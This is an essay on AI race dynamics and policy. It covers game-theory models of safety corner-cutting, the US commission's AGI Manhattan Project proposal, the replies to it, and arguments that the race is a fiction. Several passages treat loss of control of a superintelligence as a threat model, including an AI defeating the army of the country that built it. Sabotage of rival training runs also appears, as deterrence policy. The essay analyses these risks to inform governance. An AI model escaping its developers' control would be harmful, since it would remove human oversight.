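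In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). The chance of disaster is then 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*.

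Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* set to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
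| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity between them make the race more dangerous. Surprisingly, so does more information about where each team stands. A leader who can see a rival close behind has a reason to drop precautions, and a team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning unless it takes risks.

The rules that more teams and more information make the race more dangerous both have exceptions. When enmity is fairly low, as in the first two rows, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. When skill matters far more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams makes the race safer, because only weak teams cut corners and they are less likely to win against more rivals.

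The percentages are not forecasts, since nobody can measure enmity on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's most optimistic assumption is that a team can be completely safe if it goes slowly enough. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that no pace is slow enough today. The model also assumes that each team chooses only once, so it can't react to what the others do.

### Races that last longer than one move

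*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a full stop to full speed, while safety knowledge advances steadily. Whenever the leading firm's AI is more capable than safety work can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Racing is the only stable outcome if that risk is low, and pacing is the only one if it is high. In pacing, the leader stops at some distance ahead of safety knowledge and waits. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do, much as in a stag hunt.

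This is more hopeful than Moloch, because the firms in the model sometimes slow down even though they care only about profit and have no regulator. But they consider only the profits they would lose in a disaster, not the much greater harm to everyone else, so they may keep racing at a level of risk that the public would find intolerable.

Fudenberg and Koh also reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues about information. If firms can hide what they have built for a while, pacing becomes harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build up a lead before its rival notices. The conclusions differ because Armstrong and colleagues' game has only one move, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt a team to cut corners. In a longer game like Fudenberg and Koh's, firms that can see each other's progress can also punish cheating. AI companies release new models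 every few months, so the longer game is the better guide, and it supports openness about what they have inside their labs.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to quantify the problem in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The paper models three labs as they move from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing labs make this transition in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximized the labs' joint payoff would lengthen the transition to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4 percent. If only one lab slows to that rule's pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and most of the benefit is lost.

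The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions that Gan took from an example by the AI Futures Project. Gan then set the strength of the competition so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. The model adds two reasons why they race. Each lab bears only part of the danger its own speed creates, and the labs are competing for the market. Competition for the market explains 65 percent of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule, averaged over two ways of calculating it. The share is 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent. Gan agrees with the older model that having more labs makes each one race harder. Gan also cites work by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, who found that splitting the same resources among more developers shifts them from safety toward speed.

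### What people do in a race game

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how 338 people behaved in a simulated race, whereas a model can show what perfectly calculating players would do. Each person played a company competing against one other. In every round, players chose either "Safe" development, which moved them forward one step, or "Unsafe" development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more for that round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won a large prize, but could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk of a setback rose with how often the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

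Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions failed. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. Looking through the data afterward, the researchers found that players tended to copy their rivals. For a player who was level with a rival and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were almost twice as high if the rival had just played Unsafe.

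The study's title puts falling behind first, but the evidence for its effect is weaker. The effect depended on what the player had done in the previous round, and it was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis, and barely so. Han had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a slowdown, though the pair openly report their failed predictions.

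The experiment does not test the suicide race. A setback hurt only the winner, and the loser kept whatever he or she had earned, so the results cannot show whether people hold back when everyone would suffer.

Chatbots are a poor substitute for human players. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) ran the same race with AI models in groups of two to five. The models followed no common strategy. Some could reproduce the rules but still failed to track who was ahead, and presenting the same game in a different form could change their choices.

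### What the metaphors leave out

Real rivals face each other repeatedly, so each can punish the other for racing. In the original payoff example, with no catastrophe, suppose each side holds back until the other races, and then races forever. Cheating earns 10 once and 3 in every later round, while restraint keeps earning 6. Restraint is worth it if the chance of another round is at least 4 in 7, or about 57 percent. The threat of retaliation works for the many small decisions along the way, such as how long to test the next model. It works badly for the last decision, because if the first superintelligence really gives its owner lasting dominance, there is no later round in which to retaliate.

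Competitors also talk to each other, unlike the suspects in their separate cells. In a pure prisoner's dilemma talk achieves little, because each side gains by breaking a promise to hold back. Even in a stag hunt, a side that meant to race would want its rival to hold back. With both chances of catastrophe at 5 percent, it would get 4.5 if the rival held back and −2.15 if the rival raced. Its assurances therefore prove little, and Katzke and Futerman are right to want inspections as well.

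A regulator can change the payoffs by penalizing racing. In the original example, a penalty of more than 4 makes restraint the better choice whatever the other side does. Alexander says much the same about laws. But someone has to enforce the penalty, and nobody can enforce one against a great power.

Some critics think Alexander underrates ordinary decency. The hosts of the podcast Very Bad Wizards asked whether he had ignored research on human cooperation. A reply on the blog Nintil suggests that his gloomy results come from assuming people are 100 percent selfish, and that assuming 95 percent might be enough to change the results. Whether it is enough depends on the game. In the original example, if being 95 percent selfish means counting the other side's payoff at a twentieth of one's own, holding back together is worth 6.3 and racing alone is still worth 10.

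Alexander uses the demon Moloch to represent a system that no one directs. The image suits his island of ten thousand rats, which could not have met and agreed to save their art. It fits AI less well, because a small number of companies build the most advanced systems, and several of their heads attended Schumer's forum together in 2023.

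## The proposal for an American AGI Manhattan Project and the replies to it

A government could reduce the number of competitors further by backing one national effort. In November 2024 a commission of the US Congress proposed one for AGI, modeled on the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. People in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how the government might set up and protect such an effort. The idea reached the mainstream in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner published his essay series.

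### The case for racing

Aschenbrenner wrote that AGI could arrive as soon as 2027 and that vastly superhuman systems would follow about a year later. He argued that superintelligence would speed up every field of science and technology, including weapons, and give its owner a decisive military advantage. He thought China was still in the race, partly because it could steal what American companies discover.

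The military claim is more plausible than it may sound. Aschenbrenner cites the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with weapons 20 or 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed one of the world's largest armies in a ground campaign of 100 hours. If superintelligence packed decades of research into a year or two, a country that started a year late might be in Iraq's position. In Situational Awareness, he compares the resulting advantage to that of nuclear weapons.

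"Every month of lead will matter for safety too," Aschenbrenner writes. A country six months ahead could pause for three months to fix a fault, which a one-week lead would not allow. He expects aligning superhuman AI to be hard but probably achievable, according to the *Summary of Situational Awareness* on the Effective Altruism Forum.

Theft is the greatest threat to this plan. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) reproduces Aschenbrenner's warning that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. In his view, a startup cannot keep out a foreign intelligence service and should not be in charge of superintelligence anyway. Aschenbrenner (2024) therefore predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028.

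Aschenbrenner thought the obvious alternative, a treaty, would collapse because each side would be tempted to break it and would expect the other to do the same. A country that secretly started an intelligence explosion could win outright within months, whereas one that secretly built a few extra warheads would gain little, since its rival could still retaliate. This argument is the hardest part of his case to answer. He also hoped for an international safety regime, but wanted the United States to win first and then negotiate from strength.

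Aschenbrenner had a financial interest in being believed. Lawfare pointed out that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis. This justifies checking his claims carefully but not rejecting them. The blogger Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, has since reviewed the forecasts that had dates attached and finds them much more accurate on computing power and electricity than on politics, where most of what Aschenbrenner expected either has not happened or has reversed.

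An early reply, *Against Aschenbrenner*, objected that the essay was "performative", meaning it would help bring about the dangerous world that Aschenbrenner claimed only to describe. The reply drew on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who found that twentieth-century governments failed to remove threats to all humanity because they kept treating them as matters of national defense. Five months after the essay came out, an official body treated AGI the same way.

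### What the commission proposed

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report each year on what trade with China means for national security. It can only advise. All 12 members approved the *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which contains 32 recommendations. The commissioners marked ten as the most important and put the one on AGI at the top of the list.

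They asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, which would continue to build the AI. The secretary of defense would also give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority in the military supply system, which requires manufacturers to fill those orders before any others.

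Neither step concerns safety. The recommendation also does not explain how anyone would control the resulting system, a strange omission given how the commissioners defined AGI. They wrote that it is "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, and then that it "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that only equals people would meet the first part of this definition but not the second. The second part comes close to describing superintelligence, so Congress could not have told from this wording what it was supposed to buy or when the program had succeeded.

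### The evidence behind it

The recommendation opens *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the commission's chapter on AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries. Its pages on AI describe the United States as ahead of China. Chinese chipmakers were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processors. Engineers and other insiders told the New York Times that Chinese companies trailed in generative AI by at least a year, and the chairman of Alibaba put the gap at two years or more. The commissioners doubted that China could catch up by itself on high-end AI chips at scale, at least with current technology, and noted that censorship might hold back its chatbots.

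However, by June 2024, analysts thought two Chinese models had matched GPT-4 on some measures. China had put more than $150 billion of state-led investment into semiconductors since 2014. Chinese companies were also renting banned American chips through foreign cloud services.

The commission's public chapter doesn't support the claim that "China is racing towards AGI", which Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, made to Reuters. The chapter cites a 2017 Chinese plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and a 2024 initiative to spread digital technology through the economy. *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*, an expert's testimony to the commission for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, covered investment and the institutions behind commercial AI. None of this is about AGI, and a country can want everything in these documents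 without running a crash program to build a machine that surpasses every human. Helberg's colleagues may have seen better evidence in private, since they received classified briefings and can put findings in a classified annex.

It also contains mistakes that an AI specialist would probably have caught. It refers to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed (GPT-3 was a model, and ChatGPT was a later product), and says that generative AI can "transmit algorithms into text". These mistakes do not make the policy wrong, but they suggest that few people who build these systems read the draft.

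A supporter could answer that if AGI would decide the balance of power, the United States might want it as insurance even without proof of a Chinese program. The replies are mostly about the drawbacks of pursuing AGI for that reason.

### Tegmark's answer

The day after the commission published, Max Tegmark (2024) replied in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* that an AGI race "is a suicide race." He based this on his earlier argument that AGI would soon improve itself beyond anyone's control.

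The commission's own definition supported his argument, because AI research is one of the tasks at which its AGI would surpass the sharpest minds. He also argued that a government that raced would have a strong incentive to hand decisions to the AI, which might end up in charge of financial and nuclear systems. The project could therefore weaken the national defenses it was supposed to strengthen. As in Lisbon, Tegmark wanted tool AI instead, for industry, medicine and defense.

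He went too far in accusing the commission of "scientific fraud" for suggesting that AGI is almost certainly controllable. The chapter doesn't claim this, though it is wrong to leave the question out. He also called his own position the scientific consensus. Many leading researchers do think AI could cause human extinction, as the 2023 statement he cites shows, but they disagree about how likely that is and how hard control would be. A congressman who believed the risk was 5 percent would find little in this statement to change his mind about racing.

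### "The Manhattan Trap"

Katzke and Futerman wrote their December 2024 paper for that congressman. They take no position on how likely a loss of control is. They argue from two assumptions borrowed from the advocates of racing, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first.

The first assumption holds only if the machine arrives as a sudden leap, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and only if it defeats nuclear deterrence, because otherwise the loser could still threaten to destroy American cities. States would also have to understand this, because if China did not, it would not be racing and the United States would have no rival to beat.

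Nuclear weapons keep the peace between great powers because each can hurt the other terribly, even in defeat. A superintelligence that could find every hidden missile, or disable them all by hacking, would end that deterrence. China would then have to choose between accepting permanent American dominance and stopping the American project while it still could. Its leaders might bet that a cyberattack on data centers, or a limited conventional strike, would set the Americans back without provoking a nuclear reply.

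Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger, and they argue that each fails:

- China might not realize what superintelligence means. But then the United States has no reason to race.
- The United States might hide its progress. But the project would need enormous data centers, a great deal of electricity and many well-known researchers, and even the original Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.
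- China might think it could win the race itself, and so see no need to attack. But then the two sides are running close together, with no time to spare for safety.

The last of these seriously weakens Aschenbrenner's plan. He wants a long lead to allow time for caution, but that lead would also make a rival desperate enough to attack.

Espionage makes the problem worse, because the United States would be paying to develop its rival's superintelligence if Chinese spies can steal the work, and China would have more reason to use force if they can't. *America's Superintelligence Project* describes all the leading American laboratories as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated". If that is right, a crash program started before security improved would speed up both countries' work.

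There is little evidence that a state would attack, since no state has faced this choice. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. But players in a war game risk nothing, and they know that the AI in the scenario will work.

**Loss of control.** The argument is that a "decisive" AI, one that could defeat any army on Earth, could also defeat the army of the country that built it, so losing control of it would be as bad as losing a war to it. Loss of control would also be more likely, because the AI would have to improve extremely fast to leave every rival behind, perhaps by automating its own research. Engineers would then have very little time to check whether methods that worked on last month's system still work on this month's.

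A critic might reply that an advantage could also build up slowly. A country with ten times as many chips could run ten times as many copies of the same AI for years. Katzke and Futerman answer that rivals would see this coming and could copy the technology or interfere long before the lead became decisive. Their answer is plausible, but it again relies heavily on the argument about war.

**Democracy.** Whoever controlled the superintelligence would have an overwhelming advantage over Congress, the courts and the rest of the armed forces as well as over China, so winning the race could endanger American democracy, the usual reason for wanting America to win. Soldiers can refuse an illegal order, but an AI would do so only if its makers had built it to put the constitution above its operators, and a rushed, secret project is poorly suited to working out how. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial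 Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version for general readers, quotes James Madison's rule that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition" and asks how Congress could oversee an agency with such a machine.

The United States alone had the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, and no president used it to seize power at home. But a bomb is of little use for governing one's own citizens, and it took thousands of people to build and deliver. A superintelligence might need far fewer people. Katzke and Futerman agree that American dominance would be better than Chinese or Russian dominance so long as America stays a liberal democracy, but they doubt that it would remain one.

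The three dangers come one after another, and a country has to get past all of them to win. Suppose, for illustration, that it has an 80 percent chance of avoiding a war, then the same chance of keeping control, and then the same chance of remaining a democracy. Its chance of getting what it raced for is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. It also can't easily improve all three chances at once. Going faster leaves rivals less time to attack, but it also leaves engineers less time to test. Secrecy makes theft harder but keeps out the legislators and outside researchers who might notice a problem.

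Someone who favors racing can avoid the trap by making a weaker claim, that more capable AI brings a large but not decisive advantage. The risk of a preventive war would then be smaller, as would the damage if something went wrong, but there would also be less need for a Manhattan Project. Katzke and Futerman do not object to a country that only wants better technology than its rivals.

### Could anyone check?

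The paper describes the race as a trust dilemma in which both governments would rather that nobody built superintelligence. Even so, each needs to know that the other is holding back. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because of a trade-off in inspections. Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but if they see a lot, they may learn secrets that would help their own side in a war.

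Vaynman and Tristan Volpe found that this trade-off is easier when inspectors can readily tell the military version of a technology from the civilian one, and harder when the technology is deeply integrated into the economy and the armed forces. AI in general does badly on both counts, since the same model may write advertisements and plan air raids. Katzke and Futerman therefore give up on controlling AI in general. They argue that a project to build superintelligence would stand out because it needs the very largest data centers, and that nobody depends on superintelligence yet because it does not exist.

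Each country could use satellites to watch for construction and power use, without asking permission or revealing anything. Auditors, whistleblowers and monitoring devices built into chips could add to this. The paper's proposal does not include automatic military enforcement. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data center. Katzke and Futerman think the prospect of conflict alone would deter leaders who understood the danger of a race.

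Their claim that a superintelligence project would stand out is less convincing now than when they made it. It fits a government program in the desert, but companies are approaching superintelligence, if anyone is, by steadily improving their commercial models in data centers that also serve paying customers. An inspector could count the chips in such a building and still not know whether they were being used to answer questions or to design a successor. An agreement would probably have to cover the largest commercial training runs too, which matter a great deal to the economy.

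Katzke and Futerman also concede that the job would get harder if engineers learned to spread training across many small sites or needed much less computing power. They don't fully answer Aschenbrenner's worry about a sudden breakout either. Satellites can spot a new data center during the year or two it takes to build, but they are much less useful for detecting when a government suddenly repurposes one it already has. Limits on how many advanced chips each side may own would help by slowing a breakout.

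### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang based a policy on the danger of attack. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They opposed a Manhattan Project for AGI, arguing that China would act against it.

They expect rivals to sabotage any state that makes a bid for AI dominance. The rivals would start by spying, then quietly corrupt training runs, then attack data centers or their power supply through computer networks, and as a last resort bomb the data centers. Since every major power could do this to the others, none could expect its bid to succeed. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They want governments to make it more stable, for instance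 by telling each other what would trigger an attack and by building data centers far from cities. The rest of their strategy is to keep chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and to compete with China in ordinary ways, such as making more chips at home.

Like Katzke and Futerman, they think a race would provoke attacks. But they rely on the threat of attack to hold everyone back, whereas Katzke and Futerman want an agreement so that nobody has to make the threat.

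Critics doubt that the threat would work. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They cite several skeptics, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who titled their reply *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, described changes the plan would need to meet the conditions for deterrence.

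Deterrence is harder with superintelligence than with nuclear weapons. A nuclear attack is unmistakable and retaliation is nearly certain, but progress toward superintelligence has no such obvious moment. A government would have to decide how much progress was too much, detect it inside someone else's computers, and strike before it was sure. It might destroy a building and find that copies of the model were elsewhere. Even a successful strike might gain only some months, and it would mean attacking a nuclear power.

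These objections also help the advocates of racing a little. If China would not dare to attack, or could not do much harm, then the first danger in "The Manhattan Trap" is smaller than the paper suggests. Rendall and colleagues do not say that it disappears. They point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that a government might do so again if it could see that its rival's AI was in the middle of an intelligence explosion. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and which China claims.

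### The two papers against racing

In July 2025 the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum brought the objections together in *Against racing to AGI*, which argues from self-interest. They doubt that a lead would bring domination, and argue that spies may erase the lead and that racing raises the risk of nuclear conflict. They say cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence, could secure most of the benefits at much lower risk. A government could accept this argument without believing that the race is suicidal.

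In October 2026 the same two philosophers and Matthew Rendall, who studies international relations, published their paper on the "triple risk" of a race: that a rival overtakes you, that you start a war, or that people lose control of AI. It mainly adds a fuller account of how a war might start. Katzke and Futerman imagine China attacking because it correctly sees that it is about to lose. Rendall and colleagues show how mistakes could lead to war before superintelligence exists, even if the attempt to build it would have failed.

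AI capability can't be counted from the air as missiles can, and tests of it are often wrong. Two governments may therefore each believe they are ahead and expect to win a confrontation. One of them may not know that hackers have already broken into its systems. AI also speeds up warfare, which leaves less time to think. A country falling behind might let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, much as the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system was meant to allow retaliation if its leaders were dead. Several nuclear powers have promised not to do this, but Rendall and colleagues are unsure that all of them would keep the promise in a race.

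James Fearon, a political scientist, thinks fairly simple countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even against a superintelligence. If he is right, winning the race would bring a much smaller advantage. But a government that merely feared losing its deterrent might still be quick to attack in a crisis.

Rendall and colleagues also question three assumptions in Aschenbrenner's plan. The first is that the United States could reach superintelligence without China starting a war to prevent it. The second is that the United States could then frighten China into accepting its safety rules, or disarm it without intolerable harm. The third is that the American government would want to use its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues see little sign of this in an administration that has announced its pursuit of "global AI dominance" but shown little interest in alignment.

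That last objection is the strongest, because a lead helps safety only if someone decides to slow down. Officials who have spent years promising to win would find that hard, even if, as Aschenbrenner could argue, they will perhaps become more careful once the machines become more frightening.

They propose that any country that learns how to align AI share the method with its rivals. This is more modest than a treaty and does not depend on one. Each country has good reason to share, because none wants a rival to lose control of a superintelligence. The United States did something similar in the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that stop anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authority. They also want Chinese experts included in the existing international forums on AI safety.

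The comparison is imperfect because, unlike a lock on a bomb, a method that makes AI follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful, including to an army. The case for sharing such methods depends largely on whether researchers can separate the two effects. Sharing is still the easiest proposal in these papers to adopt, and a government could start on it while still racing.

### How the press told it

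News reports mostly presented the proposal as a contest with China. The Washington Times (2024) said the commission wanted AI capabilities "that surpass anything China has created", although the commission itself said American models were already ahead of China's. The Decoder's headline, *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, attributed to Congress an idea that only an advisory body had endorsed. The article also quoted the commission's finding that the two countries were "neck and neck". That finding was about emerging technologies as a whole, but a reader could easily have taken it to be about AGI. MeriTalk, a trade site on government technology, correctly called the commission an advisory body and explained what it wanted from the Pentagon.

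Reuters ran Helberg's remark about China unchallenged in a short article. Far more people will have read that article than the official report, which is nearly 800 pages long, and they had no way to know that the report did not support his remark.

The replies appeared in less prominent places. Tegmark's statement was published on his institute's website, and "The Manhattan Trap" came out as an academic paper, with a popular version following four months later as a guest commentary. By then the commission's phrase "Manhattan Project" had been circulating since the previous autumn. Explaining why such a project might fail takes several pages, but the phrase was very good for a headline because it suggests urgency, genius and victory in two words.

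### What became of the recommendation

For a time the government seemed to be moving in the commission's direction. An April 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers cited new export controls on chips, an order by President Biden to speed up the building of data centers, and President Trump's support for Stargate, a private venture whose investors had promised between $100 billion and $500 billion. The original Manhattan Project cost about $30 billion in today's money, so companies were ready to spend several times that much without an act of Congress. They did not lack the money that a crash program is supposed to provide.

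The closest thing to an official Manhattan Project came on November 24, 2025, when Trump signed an executive order called "Launching the Genesis Mission". It describes a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" and says that America is in a race for global technology dominance. The order assigns the effort to the Department of Energy, whose national laboratories grew out of the wartime program.

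The resemblance is mostly in the language. The order tells the department to connect its supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, train AI models for science on them, and apply the results to at least 20 problems in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and new materials. It does not mention AGI, and it does not give AI companies the multiyear contracts or the DX rating that the commission asked for. It provides no money, so the work depends on what Congress appropriates.

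In substance, the Genesis Mission looks more like the tool AI that Tegmark recommended, because it aims to solve named scientific problems and people can judge whether it has. He would have less reason to like its rhetoric. The department could also eventually use a platform on which AI agents plan and run experiments for AI research itself, so whether the mission stays close to tool AI depends on how the department uses the platform.

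Two years after the commission reported, the United States has no national AGI project of the kind the commission described. Rendall and colleagues note that neither the United States nor China has adopted the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and that Washington has allowed the sale of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that believed Aschenbrenner would be unlikely to sell its rival chips that could help it win the race. Dubach also counts looser export controls among the ways events have departed from his forecast.

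*Two Loops*, a March 2026 research paper by the commission's staff, repeats the definition of AGI but focuses on a different concern, which is free, open Chinese models and the data that China's factories generate when they use them. The staff warn that China might build an advantage this way even if controls on computing power succeed. A Manhattan Project for AGI would not address this, because China would gain from using AI across its industry, whoever reaches AGI first.

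## The argument that the AI race is a dangerous fiction

Some critics conclude that China is not racing the United States to AGI, because it mainly wants AI in its factories. They also reject the advice that the United States should race, and they warn that talk of a race could persuade China to join one.

The argument builds on a 2018 paper by Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh that shared the best-paper award at a conference on AI, ethics and society. They assessed the risks of the race narrative separately from the risks of an actual race. Either could lead developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely, but one can exist without the other. An official who believes in a race may waive a safety rule even if no rival is competing, and two companies may compete hard without calling it a race. Correcting the official's belief would not stop the companies from racing.

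At the time, they thought the rhetoric of a race partly reflected real changes, as companies competed for a small number of researchers and China announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. They did not call the race imaginary, but they looked for other ways to describe the work that might encourage people to collaborate.

By May 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh had gone further, arguing in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" that the story of the two superpowers competing for dominance began as a fiction and in important ways still is one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes his reasoning that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, but almost everyone promoting the stronger versions of this story is in the West. He does see a race to AGI, but between companies, most of them American.

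Ó hÉigeartaigh takes the possibility of superintelligence seriously. He thinks it plausible that the leader in AI could one day use it to speed up AI research and gain a lasting advantage over everyone else. He worries that some officials expect this while others see an ordinary contest over an important technology. He asks whether mutual assured destruction would have kept the peace if political leaders had held vastly different ideas of what a nuclear weapon could do.

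### How a false belief could come true

Suppose that nobody is lying, but American officials wrongly think that China is racing to AGI. They support bigger data centers at home and restrict China's supply of chips. Whatever Chinese officials had planned before, they now have reason to think that the United States wants lasting dominance, so they spend more. The Americans then take the spending as proof that they were right all along.

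The earlier stag hunt shows how race talk alone might start a race. With a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, a government does better by holding back only if it is at least about 66 percent sure that its rival will too. A Washington that is 80 percent sure holds back, but it races if race talk lowers its confidence to 50 percent, even though nothing in China has changed. Beijing then has to react to an American race that is real.

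Something similar happened with missiles in the late 1950s, when many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, partly because Nikita Khrushchev boasted about them. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful. The United States went ahead with a large build-up anyway, and the Soviet Union spent much of the decade catching up. Moscow had other reasons to build, but the mistaken belief in a Soviet lead helped to drive the build-up on both sides.

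For AI, the best evidence concerns chips. Paul Triolo, a China technology analyst, describes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* how Washington's general concern about the misuse of AI became a fear that China might reach AGI first. Officials then sought to help American companies pursue AGI and to slow China down, starting with broad export controls in October 2022. Rhodium Group's *The real stakes of the AI race* describes a "snowball effect" since then, in which tougher American measures push China to look for ways to retaliate, possibly around Taiwan. A 2025 essay in Phenomenal World argues that the controls may have done as much to encourage Chinese companies to innovate as to hold them back.

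These reactions fit the theory but do not confirm all of it. China had been putting state money into semiconductors since 2014, eight years before the controls, so it would have wanted its own chips anyway. Making chips is also different from racing to AGI, though a country that decided to race would need chips.

A false belief in a race may also become true once both sides hold it. The Sinica Podcast recorded a conference on relations between the two countries, where a moderator asked whether "rivalry" was the right word for what is happening in technology. One answer was "yes, because both sides believe it is". Samm Sacks of the think tank New America replied that rivalry "serves specific actors and specific interests".

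### Who uses the story

"When the Chips Are Down", an April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, examines those interests by looking at technology companies as power brokers in the US–China race. One co-author presented much of the same evidence in Transformer. American fears of losing to China date from 2017, when Beijing published its plan to lead in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman sought billions of dollars in government money for OpenAI, telling American intelligence officials that China already had an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

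In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, it would fall behind Chinese competitors. He was testifying after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited the need to beat it as a reason to relax copyright rules on training data.

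The story of a race with China gives little guidance on policy, because it has been used to argue both for selling China advanced chips and for withholding them. Biden's officials used it to justify withholding them, as Anthropic wanted. Under Trump, Nvidia argued that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology, and thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own.

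The companies may still be right about China, since people often profit from saying things that are true. The critics have connections too, and one foundation has funded people on both sides of this argument. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also funded CSET and RAND, two of the research organizations that seem to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking about AGI and China.

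*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a separate study of the Senate's AI oversight hearings of 2023 and 2024, gives some support to the account of lobbying. It finds that industry witnesses frequently appealed to rivalry between countries. They also linked AI to American values. Altman, for example, talked about small businesses.

### Would dropping the rules help anyone win?

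*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, asks whether a country that gave up its safety rules to win the AI race would become safer. It leaves aside whether the race metaphor is accurate. Some politicians assume that the country would be safer. Vice President Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. Three months later the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which never became law. Its supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the AI arms race to China.

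Abiri argues that this strategy makes sense only if three things are true: the lead will last, rules slow developers down a great deal, and racing ahead without safeguards improves national security. He rejects all three. Against the first, he cites Stanford's 2025 AI Index, in which the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months. A country that gives up a safety rule to get a few months ahead may soon lose that lead and still be without the rule.

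He is less convincing on the second point. He credits environmental standards with creating the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD. Tesla did earn a lot from selling emissions credits to other carmakers, but rules that reward a company for making a new product are very different from rules that make it test a product before release. Testing does delay release, and the better question is whether the delay is worth it. Critics in Lawfare argue that American superiority in AI brings some benefit, but not enough to justify exempting AI from the cost-benefit analysis that every other technology gets.

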